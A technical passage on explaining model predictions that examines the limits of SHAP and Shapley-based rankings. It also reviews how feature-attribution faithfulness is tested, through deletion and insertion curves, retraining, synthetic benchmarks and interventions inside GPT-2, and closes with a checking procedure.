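The estimates are right on average, and they always add up to the correct total because the contributions in every order do, but they can be noisy. In the example with the unused x2, that feature contributes 0.81 in half of the orders and 0 in the other half, so the standard deviation of its contribution is 0.405. Averaging 100 random orders leaves a standard error of 0.04, and halving it takes 400 orders. Burk and colleagues use the variation between orders to decide when to stop sampling, but they do not offer it as a confidence interval because nobody knows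 how often such an interval would contain the true value.

### The claim that exact SHAP scores can mislead

Extrapolation and sampling noise are problems of computation. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) makes a more basic objection, which is that even exact SHAP scores can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, review the evidence since then. One of their examples has two binary features:

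| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The task is to explain the output of 1 at (1, 1). Fixing x1 at 1 guarantees this output, whatever the value of x2. But if all four rows are equally likely, the SHAP score is 0 for x1 and 0.25 for x2.

The average output is 0.75. Learning that x1 is 1 raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1 if x2 is unknown, and lowers it from 1.25 to 1 if x2 is known to be 1. These effects cancel, so x1's SHAP value is 0. SHAP validly divides the difference between 1 and 0.75, but a reader who takes the 0 to mean that x1 is unimportant will be badly wrong. Single removals do better here, because changing x1 to 0 moves the output from 1 to 1.5, while changing x2 to 0 leaves it at 1.

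Létoffé and colleagues also construct continuous models with the same scores, so the problem is not limited to small tables. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) gives an example with four features in which SHAP ranks the only relevant feature last.

Their remedy keeps the Shapley formula but changes u. The new u(S) is 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the same output and 0 otherwise. In the example above, x1 scores 1 and x2 scores 0. A feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant, meaning it belongs to no minimal set of features that guarantees the output. For complex models, their tool nuSHAP checks the guarantee only on a sample of inputs and estimates the scores by sampling.

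Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP with SHAP on ten tabular datasets and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using the same sampled inputs for both tools. They measured agreement by rank-biased overlap on the top five features, which gives the most weight to the first. The mean overlap ranged from 0.84 on the iris flower data to 0.00 on MNIST, and was at most 0.21 on four other datasets. Running times were similar overall, though SHAP was faster on the small tables and nuSHAP was faster on MNIST (49 seconds per image against 281).

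The conclusion that there is essentially no correlation between the two tools is too strong for the small tables, although chance raises the overlap there. The iris data have only four features, so two random rankings would have an average overlap of 0.41, and two identical ones would reach 0.94. Ties also affect the comparison, because the new score gives every irrelevant feature exactly 0, which leaves their order arbitrary.

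The experiment shows that the tools disagree, but it doesn't show that SHAP is wrong. The new score also has a limitation, because a single exception breaks a guarantee. If fixing a set of features preserves the output for 99.9% of inputs, the set has a value of 0, the same as a set that preserves it for none.

Létoffé and colleagues argue that scientists should reassess the main conclusions of the many publications that rely on SHAP. They quote the defence that SHAP has contributed to significant discoveries in leading journals, and reply that popularity cannot establish rigour. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a study of how to assign responsibility for the answers to database queries, takes the criticism seriously and suggests other measures derived from the Shapley value as possible replacements for SHAP. Readers can check the counterexamples by hand, so the remaining disagreement is about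 how often such cancellation occurs in real models, which the comparison with nuSHAP does not measure.

### Shapley values and minimal sufficient subsets

Some methods, such as the procedure of Carter and colleagues, return a sufficient subset of features instead of scoring every feature. The subset is minimal if it contains no smaller sufficient set. Camburu and colleagues compare the two kinds of explanation on a toy model of film reviews. The model returns 0.9 if the review contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0.

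| Words in the review | Output | Shapley values | Minimal sufficient subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| good, nice | 0.7 | nice 0.40, good 0.30 | nice |
| nice, very, good | 0.9 | good 0.417, nice 0.367, very 0.116 | very, good |

In the first review, the Shapley values do not show that "good" is redundant. In the second, "nice" scores three times as high as "very", although the model stops before checking for "nice". The score reflects what would happen if other words were missing. Camburu and colleagues accept both explanations as correct answers to different questions.

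Subsets have limitations too. Another toy model adds up the opinions in a beer review that praises the appearance (+1) and the smell (+0.6) but criticises the taste (−0.6). The smell and taste scores cancel, so the words about the appearance are sufficient for the output of 1, and the subset omits two of the three opinions the model used. The Shapley values include all three, but give the words "smell", "appearance" and "taste" scores of 0.15, 0.12 and 0.03, although the model treats the three aspects equally.

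Removing words can distort both kinds of explanation. A third model scores only the smell, and attaches each opinion to the nearest aspect. In "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell", deleting "Tastes" makes the model apply "horrible" to the smell, so "Tastes" gets twice the Shapley value of "peculiar", the only opinion that counted toward the score, while the subset is correct in this case.

Camburu and colleagues suggest using both explanations together, which is sensible for short inputs. For the first review, the subset shows that "nice" is enough, and the Shapley values also show that "good" would have mattered without it. However, the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies its axioms, and the subsets have no similar guarantee of uniqueness. Covert and colleagues found that methods that select a best set satisfy counterparts of the symmetry and dummy axioms, but apparently not of efficiency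 or linearity, and that the properties they do satisfy allow more than one method.

### What a Shapley ranking says about the best k features

The second film review also shows that keeping the features with the highest Shapley values can miss a better set of the same size. The top two words, "good" and "nice", produce an output of 0.7, while "very" and "good" produce the full 0.9. A Shapley value measures what a feature adds to a random set, which may contain none of the features ranked above it.

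Redundant columns make this worse. Suppose y = a + b, where a and b are independent and have variances of 3 and 1, and the table contains two identical columns for a. In any ordering, the first copy adds 3 to the explained variance and the second adds nothing, so conditional SAGE gives each copy a score of 1.5 and b a score of 1. The two copies rank highest but together explain only 75% of the variance, while one copy and b would explain all of it. With four copies, each scores 0.75 and b ranks first, although b explains only 25% of the variance on its own.

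The same thing can happen without exact copies. In the earlier example with y = x1 + x2 and x3 = y + noise, the Shapley values of R² are 0.38 for x3 and 0.31 each for x1 and x2. x3 scores highest, although a model with x1 and x2 does not need it. *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation* (2020) proves that a redundant feature can score higher than all the features in the smallest fully predictive set combined. Recursive elimination based on Shapley values does not solve the problem, because it keeps any redundant feature that scores higher than the weakest necessary one.

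In *WeightedSHAP*, Kwon and Zou (2022) judge a feature ranking for a single prediction by how closely the top k features reproduce the model's output, summing the error over every k. Take the model 1.5·x1 + x2, where the features are standard normal with correlation 0.6, at the point (0.5, −1). The output is −0.25. The expected output is 1.05 given x1 alone and −1.90 given x2 alone, so x1 is the better single feature because its estimate is closer to the output. But the conditional SHAP values are 1.35 for x1 and −1.60 for x2, which puts x2 first by absolute value. Kwon and Zou found that the region where SHAP ranks the worse single feature first grows with the correlation.

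A Shapley value gives equal weight to what a feature adds to small, medium and large sets, but some of these sizes may be more informative than others, so equal weighting may not give the best ranking. Equal weights follow from the efficiency axiom, which is unnecessary for ranking because multiplying every score by the same number leaves the order unchanged. An alternative method learns the weights from data. On several real datasets, its top features reproduced the model's predictions better than SHAP's did.

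A conditional SAGE value of zero is more useful for selection. With the best possible models, no feature can earn a negative amount, so an average of zero means that the feature adds nothing to any set and is safe to drop. A positive value does not mean that the feature is worth keeping. Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, illustrate this with a chain in which x2 is x1 plus noise, x3 is x2 plus noise, and y is x3 plus noise, with every variance equal to 1 at each step. Once x3 is known, the other two are useless, but they still receive 39% of the credit:

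| Feature | Average over orders (Shapley) | Minimum over orders |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| x2 | 0.83 | 0 |
| x3 | 1.83 | 1 |

Zheng and Raskutti therefore replace the average with the minimum, which correctly singles out x3. This works if a feature that adds nothing to one set also adds nothing to any larger set. The coin-toss example violates that condition, and all three of its features have a minimum of zero. Their Shapley values don't help in choosing a pair either, because all three equal 1/6.

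## Testing a ranking against what the model uses

Faithfulness is the degree to which scores match the measured effects of intervening on the model. A ranking can look sensible to an expert, stay stable across samples and satisfy Shapley's axioms without being faithful. Four kinds of test are in common use:

| Test | What a good result supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or delete the top k features | These features drive this model's output | The result depends on the replacement rule |
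| Retrain after deletion | A new model cannot find the same information elsewhere | The test studies a different model |
| Data with a known answer | The method can recover a known function | The model may have learned a different function |
| Intervene on a component | Changing this component changes the output | Single interventions miss redundancy |

### Keeping or deleting the top k

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for text classifiers, use two formulas for the probability of the class that the model predicted on the full input:

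comprehensiveness = probability on the full input − probability with the top k features deleted

sufficiency = probability on the full input − probability with only the top k features kept

A good ranking has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. A deletion curve shows the output at every k as features are removed, and an insertion curve shows it as features are added to an empty input. Suppose a model adds 0.40 for feature A, 0.30 for B, 0.15 for C and 0.05 for D, and a deleted feature adds nothing. With all four features, the output is 0.90.

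| Features deleted or added | Delete A first | Delete D first | Insert A first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.71 |

At k = 2, the ranking A, B, C, D has a comprehensiveness of 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 and a sufficiency of 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. The averages in the last row are the areas under the curves. These areas were used earlier as deletion and insertion scores for image regions.

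Deleting the least important features first gives the insertion curve in reverse, so it adds no information if the replacement rule is the same. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) proves that when the best subsets are nested, the ranking with the largest insertion area gives the best subset at every size. Evaluating every size is impractical for an image with 50,176 pixels, but averaging over randomly chosen sizes gives an unbiased estimate of the area. For outputs between 0 and 1, Møller and colleagues' bound implies that an estimate from 100 sizes is within 0.14 of the true area at least 95% of the time.

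DeYoung and colleagues average comprehensiveness over several fractions of the text, up to the top 50% of tokens, and report the result for random scores as a reference point. On film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.187 for LIME and 0.058 for random scores. They also found that agreement with human judgement is separate from comprehensiveness. On yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, a network's attention weights matched the evidence that people had marked far better (0.525) than LIME (0.073) or random scores (0.074) did. But comprehensiveness was only 0.010 for attention and 0.028 for LIME, so neither ranking found much that the model depended on.

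A model's developer can also inflate the results. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a wrapper that changes the model's output when it detects that a test has deleted part of the input. On one dataset, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of random importance scores from 0.05 to 0.65 without changing the model's predictive performance. LIME reached 0.16 on the unmodified model. Comprehensiveness is therefore safer for comparing feature rankings of one fixed model than for comparing models.

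### How the replacement rule can decide the winner

A deletion test needs a replacement rule, just as a perturbation method does. If both use the same rule, the method has a head start. Take f = 3·x1 + x2 at the point (0.1, 1):

| Measure | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 3 | 1 |
| Gradient × input, baseline 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Change in output when 0 replaces the feature | 0.3 | 1 |
| Typical change when noise of size 1 is added | 3 | 1 |

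Tests that insert zeros and tests that add noise both measure real effects, but of different interventions, so they can favour different attribution methods. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves this for linear models. With zeros, gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all achieve the best possible deletion score. With uniform noise, the best methods are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

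Picard and colleagues then compared more than 15 methods on the image classifier ResNet-50. The methods' ranking by deletion score changed substantially with the replacement rule. Their ranking by insertion score was more stable across 11 rules, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data. A high insertion score may therefore mostly reflect how quickly a method's feature ranking turns a strange image into a recognisable one.

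*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) found a milder version of the problem in breast MRI scans. Two methods that use gradients inside the network, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, consistently did best on deletion, but which of them came first depended on the replacement rule. A deletion test may therefore separate good methods from poor ones without reliably ranking close competitors.

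A method can also gain an advantage by optimising the test score itself. Møller and colleagues train a network to produce rankings with a large insertion area, so a high insertion score mainly shows that the training worked. Their other tests are more informative, including a check that the scores change when the explained model's weights are randomised. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that Value Zeroing, which scores each token by the effect of zeroing it, should in theory be unbeatable when the test measures changes in probability. This is true when one token is deleted, but not when several are, because two redundant tokens would both score zero. The paper counts changes in the predicted class rather than in probability, which may weaken Value Zeroing's advantage.

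Using several rules is a partial remedy. Bluecher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, subtract the average of the most-important-first deletion curve from the average of the least-important-first curve. In the example with features A to D, that gives 0.49 − 0.19 = 0.30. They report that this measure ranks methods consistently across 40 replacement strategies. Picard and colleagues tried it with more methods and a broader choice of rules, and found that some disagreement remained. Publishing the result for each rule is better than publishing only a combined score.

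Picard and colleagues also optimised a replacement image for each network so that the inputs to the network's last layer are all zero. This image removed more information than the usual fills and stayed closer to the training distribution. They reject generative fills because the new content may restore the evidence that was removed, such as the snow that a classifier uses to recognise huskies.

### Retraining after deletion

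Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) to separate the loss of information from missingness bias, the effect of the gaps themselves:

1. Score every feature of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-scoring fraction of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
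4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and repeat for other fractions. A better ranking causes a faster fall.

Replacing a random 90% of pixels in ImageNet images reduced accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5% without retraining, but only to 63.5% with retraining. Most of the drop without retraining therefore came from the unfamiliar images. A smaller check used 16 features, four of them informative, ranked in exactly the wrong order. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made this ranking look good, but with retraining it did not fall until the 12 uninformative features had been removed.

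Plain gradients, integrated gradients and a third basic method did no better than random rankings in the large-scale tests. Two methods that combine many noisy gradient estimates, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did much better. The full comparison covered 18 methods, five fractions and three datasets with five repeats, for a total of 1,350 trained networks.

As with refitting importance, the new network can rely on a redundant copy of a deleted feature and lose almost no accuracy. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until a whole redundant group is gone, and suggest looking for a sudden drop as the fraction of deleted features grows. Such a drop can reveal the redundancy but not which copy the original model used.

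The shape of a deleted region can also leak the label. If a method deletes a bird-shaped region, a new network can learn to recognise the outline of the hole. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, whose alternative test appears below, count this leakage among the main weaknesses of retraining.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found another bias, which favors smooth score maps. On bird photographs, retrained accuracy was 71% after deleting a random half of the pixels and 28% after deleting one random rectangle of the same area, though neither choice uses information about the model. Song and colleagues then smoothed the score maps of several methods, which cannot add information about the model either. Smoothing improved the test result in 74 to 78 of 81 comparisons, depending on the filter and the version of the test.

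A two-feature example by Song and colleagues shows how this is possible. The label equals x1, and x2 is unrelated to it. One method's ranking depends on the model, so it sometimes puts x2 first. A second method always puts x1 first, whatever the model. The second does better after retraining because it always deletes the useful feature, although its ranking contains no information about the model. ROAR is a reasonable test of whether a ranking finds information in the data, but a poor test of whether it identifies what a given network uses.

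### Deletions that the model has learned to handle

A cheaper approach is to fine-tune the network once on randomly masked inputs, much like the earlier remedy for missingness bias. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, do this without using any method's scores, so the masks cannot leak a ranking. The test then deletes no more features than the fine-tuning did:

share of top features deleted = min(chosen share, largest number deleted in fine-tuning / number of top features)

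Suppose an input has 1,000 features, fine-tuning deleted up to 100 of them, and a method marks 400 as important. Even if the analyst wanted to delete 200 of those 400, the test would delete only 100, chosen at random, because fine-tuning never deleted more than that.

Zheng and colleagues checked their test by adding increasing amounts of random error to a good method's scores, which produced versions whose correct order they knew. On images, text and time series, their test recovered that order better than earlier tests did. Ordinary deletion sometimes rated random scores above scores that matched the known answer.

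The tested network then differs from the original. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids this mismatch by deploying the fine-tuned model itself. It trains RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, to classify both whole and masked text, and performance did not fall on any of 16 datasets. This is the better solution for a team that has not yet released its model, but it cannot help someone auditing a finished one.

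### A tabular benchmark with known attributions

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, compares five methods on generated data. Each of three tasks has 5,000 rows, 20 features and three classes. A formula gives each class a score, and the class with the highest score after a little random noise becomes the label:

- *Linear*: each score is a weighted sum of the same five features.
- *Sparse nonlinear*: the scores use five features in terms such as sin(x0) + x1².
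- *Interaction*: the scores use six features in terms such as x0·x1 + x2.

The remaining 14 or 15 features are noise. The known attribution for a feature is the derivative of the true class score times the feature's difference from its mean. Katakam trained a neural network on each task and evaluated the methods on the correctly classified rows among 1,000 test rows, repeating everything with four random seeds.

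AGOP-IxG, Katakam's own method, is a form of gradient × input. It first multiplies the gradient by a matrix built from the gradients on the training data, which strengthens common directions and removes rare ones. In the table, each cell gives the average rank correlation with the known attribution, followed by the share of importance that went to noise features:

| Method | Linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interaction | Seconds per task |
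|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 (7%) | 0.52 (24%) | 0.53 (40%) | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| SHAP | 0.64 (16%) | 0.51 (41%) | 0.47 (50%) | 33 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 (25%) | 0.40 (45%) | 0.43 (53%) | 2.0 |
| Gradient × input | 0.52 (30%) | 0.40 (46%) | 0.43 (54%) | 0.01 |
| LIME | 0.70 (17%) | 0.36 (62%) | 0.23 (63%) | 14 to 15 |

Giving every feature the same score would put 70% to 75% of the importance on noise, so LIME was close to uninformative on the last two tasks. However, it found the top five features slightly more often than AGOP-IxG on the linear task. SHAP was more accurate than the two standard gradient methods on every task, but took over 3,000 times as long as gradient × input.

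The design favours AGOP-IxG in two ways. First, the known attribution is gradient × input computed on the true function. Suppose x0·x1 is 1.5 and x2 is 1. Gradient × input gives x0 and x1 a score of 1.5 each and ranks them above x2. With baselines of zero, exact Shapley values give them 0.75 each and rank them below x2. The benchmark would count the Shapley ranking as wrong, although it is a correct answer to a different question. This cannot fully explain AGOP-IxG's result, because plain gradient × input did worse than SHAP.

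Second, the networks reached 100% accuracy on the training rows of the two nonlinear tasks despite random noise in the labels, so they had memorised some of that noise. Such networks probably use the noise features a little, and a faithful score should reflect this. The benchmark is therefore stronger evidence that AGOP-IxG recovers the function behind the data than that it reflects what the network uses.

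Katakam also ran the retraining test on two real datasets, replacing up to half of the features with their averages. The score is the area under the accuracy curve from 0% to 50% deletion, where lower is better:

| Method | Adult income | Credit default |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.394 | 0.381 |
| Gradient × input | 0.394 | 0.383 |
| LIME | 0.395 | 0.374 |
| SHAP | 0.397 | 0.376 |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.401 | 0.379 |

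Katakam concludes that the five methods find comparably important features, but the test had little power to distinguish them. On the income data, the area would have been 0.408 if accuracy had never fallen from its initial 81.5%, so even the best ranking lowered average accuracy by less than three percentage points. On the credit data, the initial accuracy of 77.4% was no better than predicting "no default" for everyone, since about 78% of the customers did not default.

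### Intervening on features inside GPT-2

For a feature inside a network, a test can change the feature directly. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, did this with a sparse autoencoder, which turns the activity after layer 7 of GPT-2 Small into 32,768 features, most of them zero for any given sentence. The procedure was:

1. Train two probes, which are small models that predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review is positive. The linear probe was 76% accurate, and a neural-network probe with 116 of the features was 74% accurate.
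2. Score the features with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input, using the probe's output, and average over 2,000 sentences.
3. Intervene in GPT-2 itself. Ablation sets a feature to zero, and steering adds a fixed amount to it.
4. Measure the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful".
5. Compute the rank correlation between scores and effects, first by size (importance) and then with signs (direction).

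These are the correlations for the neural-network probe and steering at the last token:

| | SHAP | Integrated gradients | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| With SHAP scores | – | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| With integrated gradients | 0.62 | – | 0.80 |
| With effects, importance | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| With effects, direction | −0.16 | −0.05 | −0.03 |

Only the two correlations of 0.28 differed significantly from zero after correction for multiple tests. When Xie and Al-Moubayed instead drew 20 features at random, ten times, no individual correlation was significant after correction. The three methods agreed with one another well by the standards of the field. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation was below 0.5. But all three explained the same probe with the same reference data, so they could easily share the same errors, and their agreement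 is not evidence of faithfulness.

However, the weak correlations don't show that SHAP misdescribed the probes. For the linear probe, all three methods give the same scores, and those scores are exact, yet their correlation with the size of the effects was only 0.26. Part of the gap must come from other sources, such as differences between how the probe and GPT-2 use the features.

The direction results have a simpler problem. For the linear probe, a feature's average score is its weight times the difference between its average activity in the scored sentences and in the reference sentences. Both sets come from the same dataset, so this difference and the sign of the score are mostly sampling noise. The probe's raw weights avoid this problem, and they had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effects.

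Scores for individual sentences avoid the averaging. In 100 sentences, with inactive features included, they predicted the size of ablation effects much better than average scores did. Much of this advantage came from reflecting which features were active, since ablating an inactive feature does nothing. Among active features, with the neural-network probe, average scores predicted size better (a correlation of 0.37 against 0.08). Sentence-level scores predicted direction better, though their correlation with it was still very weak (0.09, against −0.44 for average scores).

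Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew the cause of the change. In 100 pairs they added a clause such as "it was wonderful", and in another 100 they deleted the only sentiment word. They then tested how well the scores identified the features whose activity had changed. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a changed feature ranks above an unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5. SHAP reached 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520 for deletions.

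They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Another likely reason is that the scores are computed on the edited sentence, in which the deleted word's features may already be inactive. Scoring the original sentence as well would help distinguish these explanations. The study covers one small model, one layer, one autoencoder and one task, so its correlations may not hold for larger models.

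### A checking procedure

1. Decide whether the claim is about one fixed model or about the data. Keep the model fixed for the first and retrain for the second.
2. Use inputs that played no part in producing the ranking.
3. Delete random features in growing numbers. If accuracy collapses, as it did on ImageNet, the model is reacting to the gaps themselves. Use a gentler replacement rule, delete fewer features, or fine-tune on random masks.
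4. Draw deletion and insertion curves for the ranking, for random rankings and for a simple ranking that ignores the model, such as an edge detector for images. Compare them at the sizes k that matter for the decision.
5. Repeat with at least two replacement rules, including one that none of the competing methods uses, and report each result.
6. Intervene on a few high-ranked and low-ranked features one at a time. Then replace many low-ranked features together to check for redundancy.
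7. For a table, add a column of noise and a copy of a strong column, and retrain. On held-out rows, the noise should score near zero, and the copy will show how the method treats duplicates.
8. Check that the order is stable across samples, and record the replacement rule, baseline and sizes tested alongside the ranking.

A ranking that clearly beats the simple alternatives under every plausible rule is good enough for choosing which features to keep. If it beats them under only one rule, the claim should include that rule, for example "these pixels matter most when they are replaced with black".
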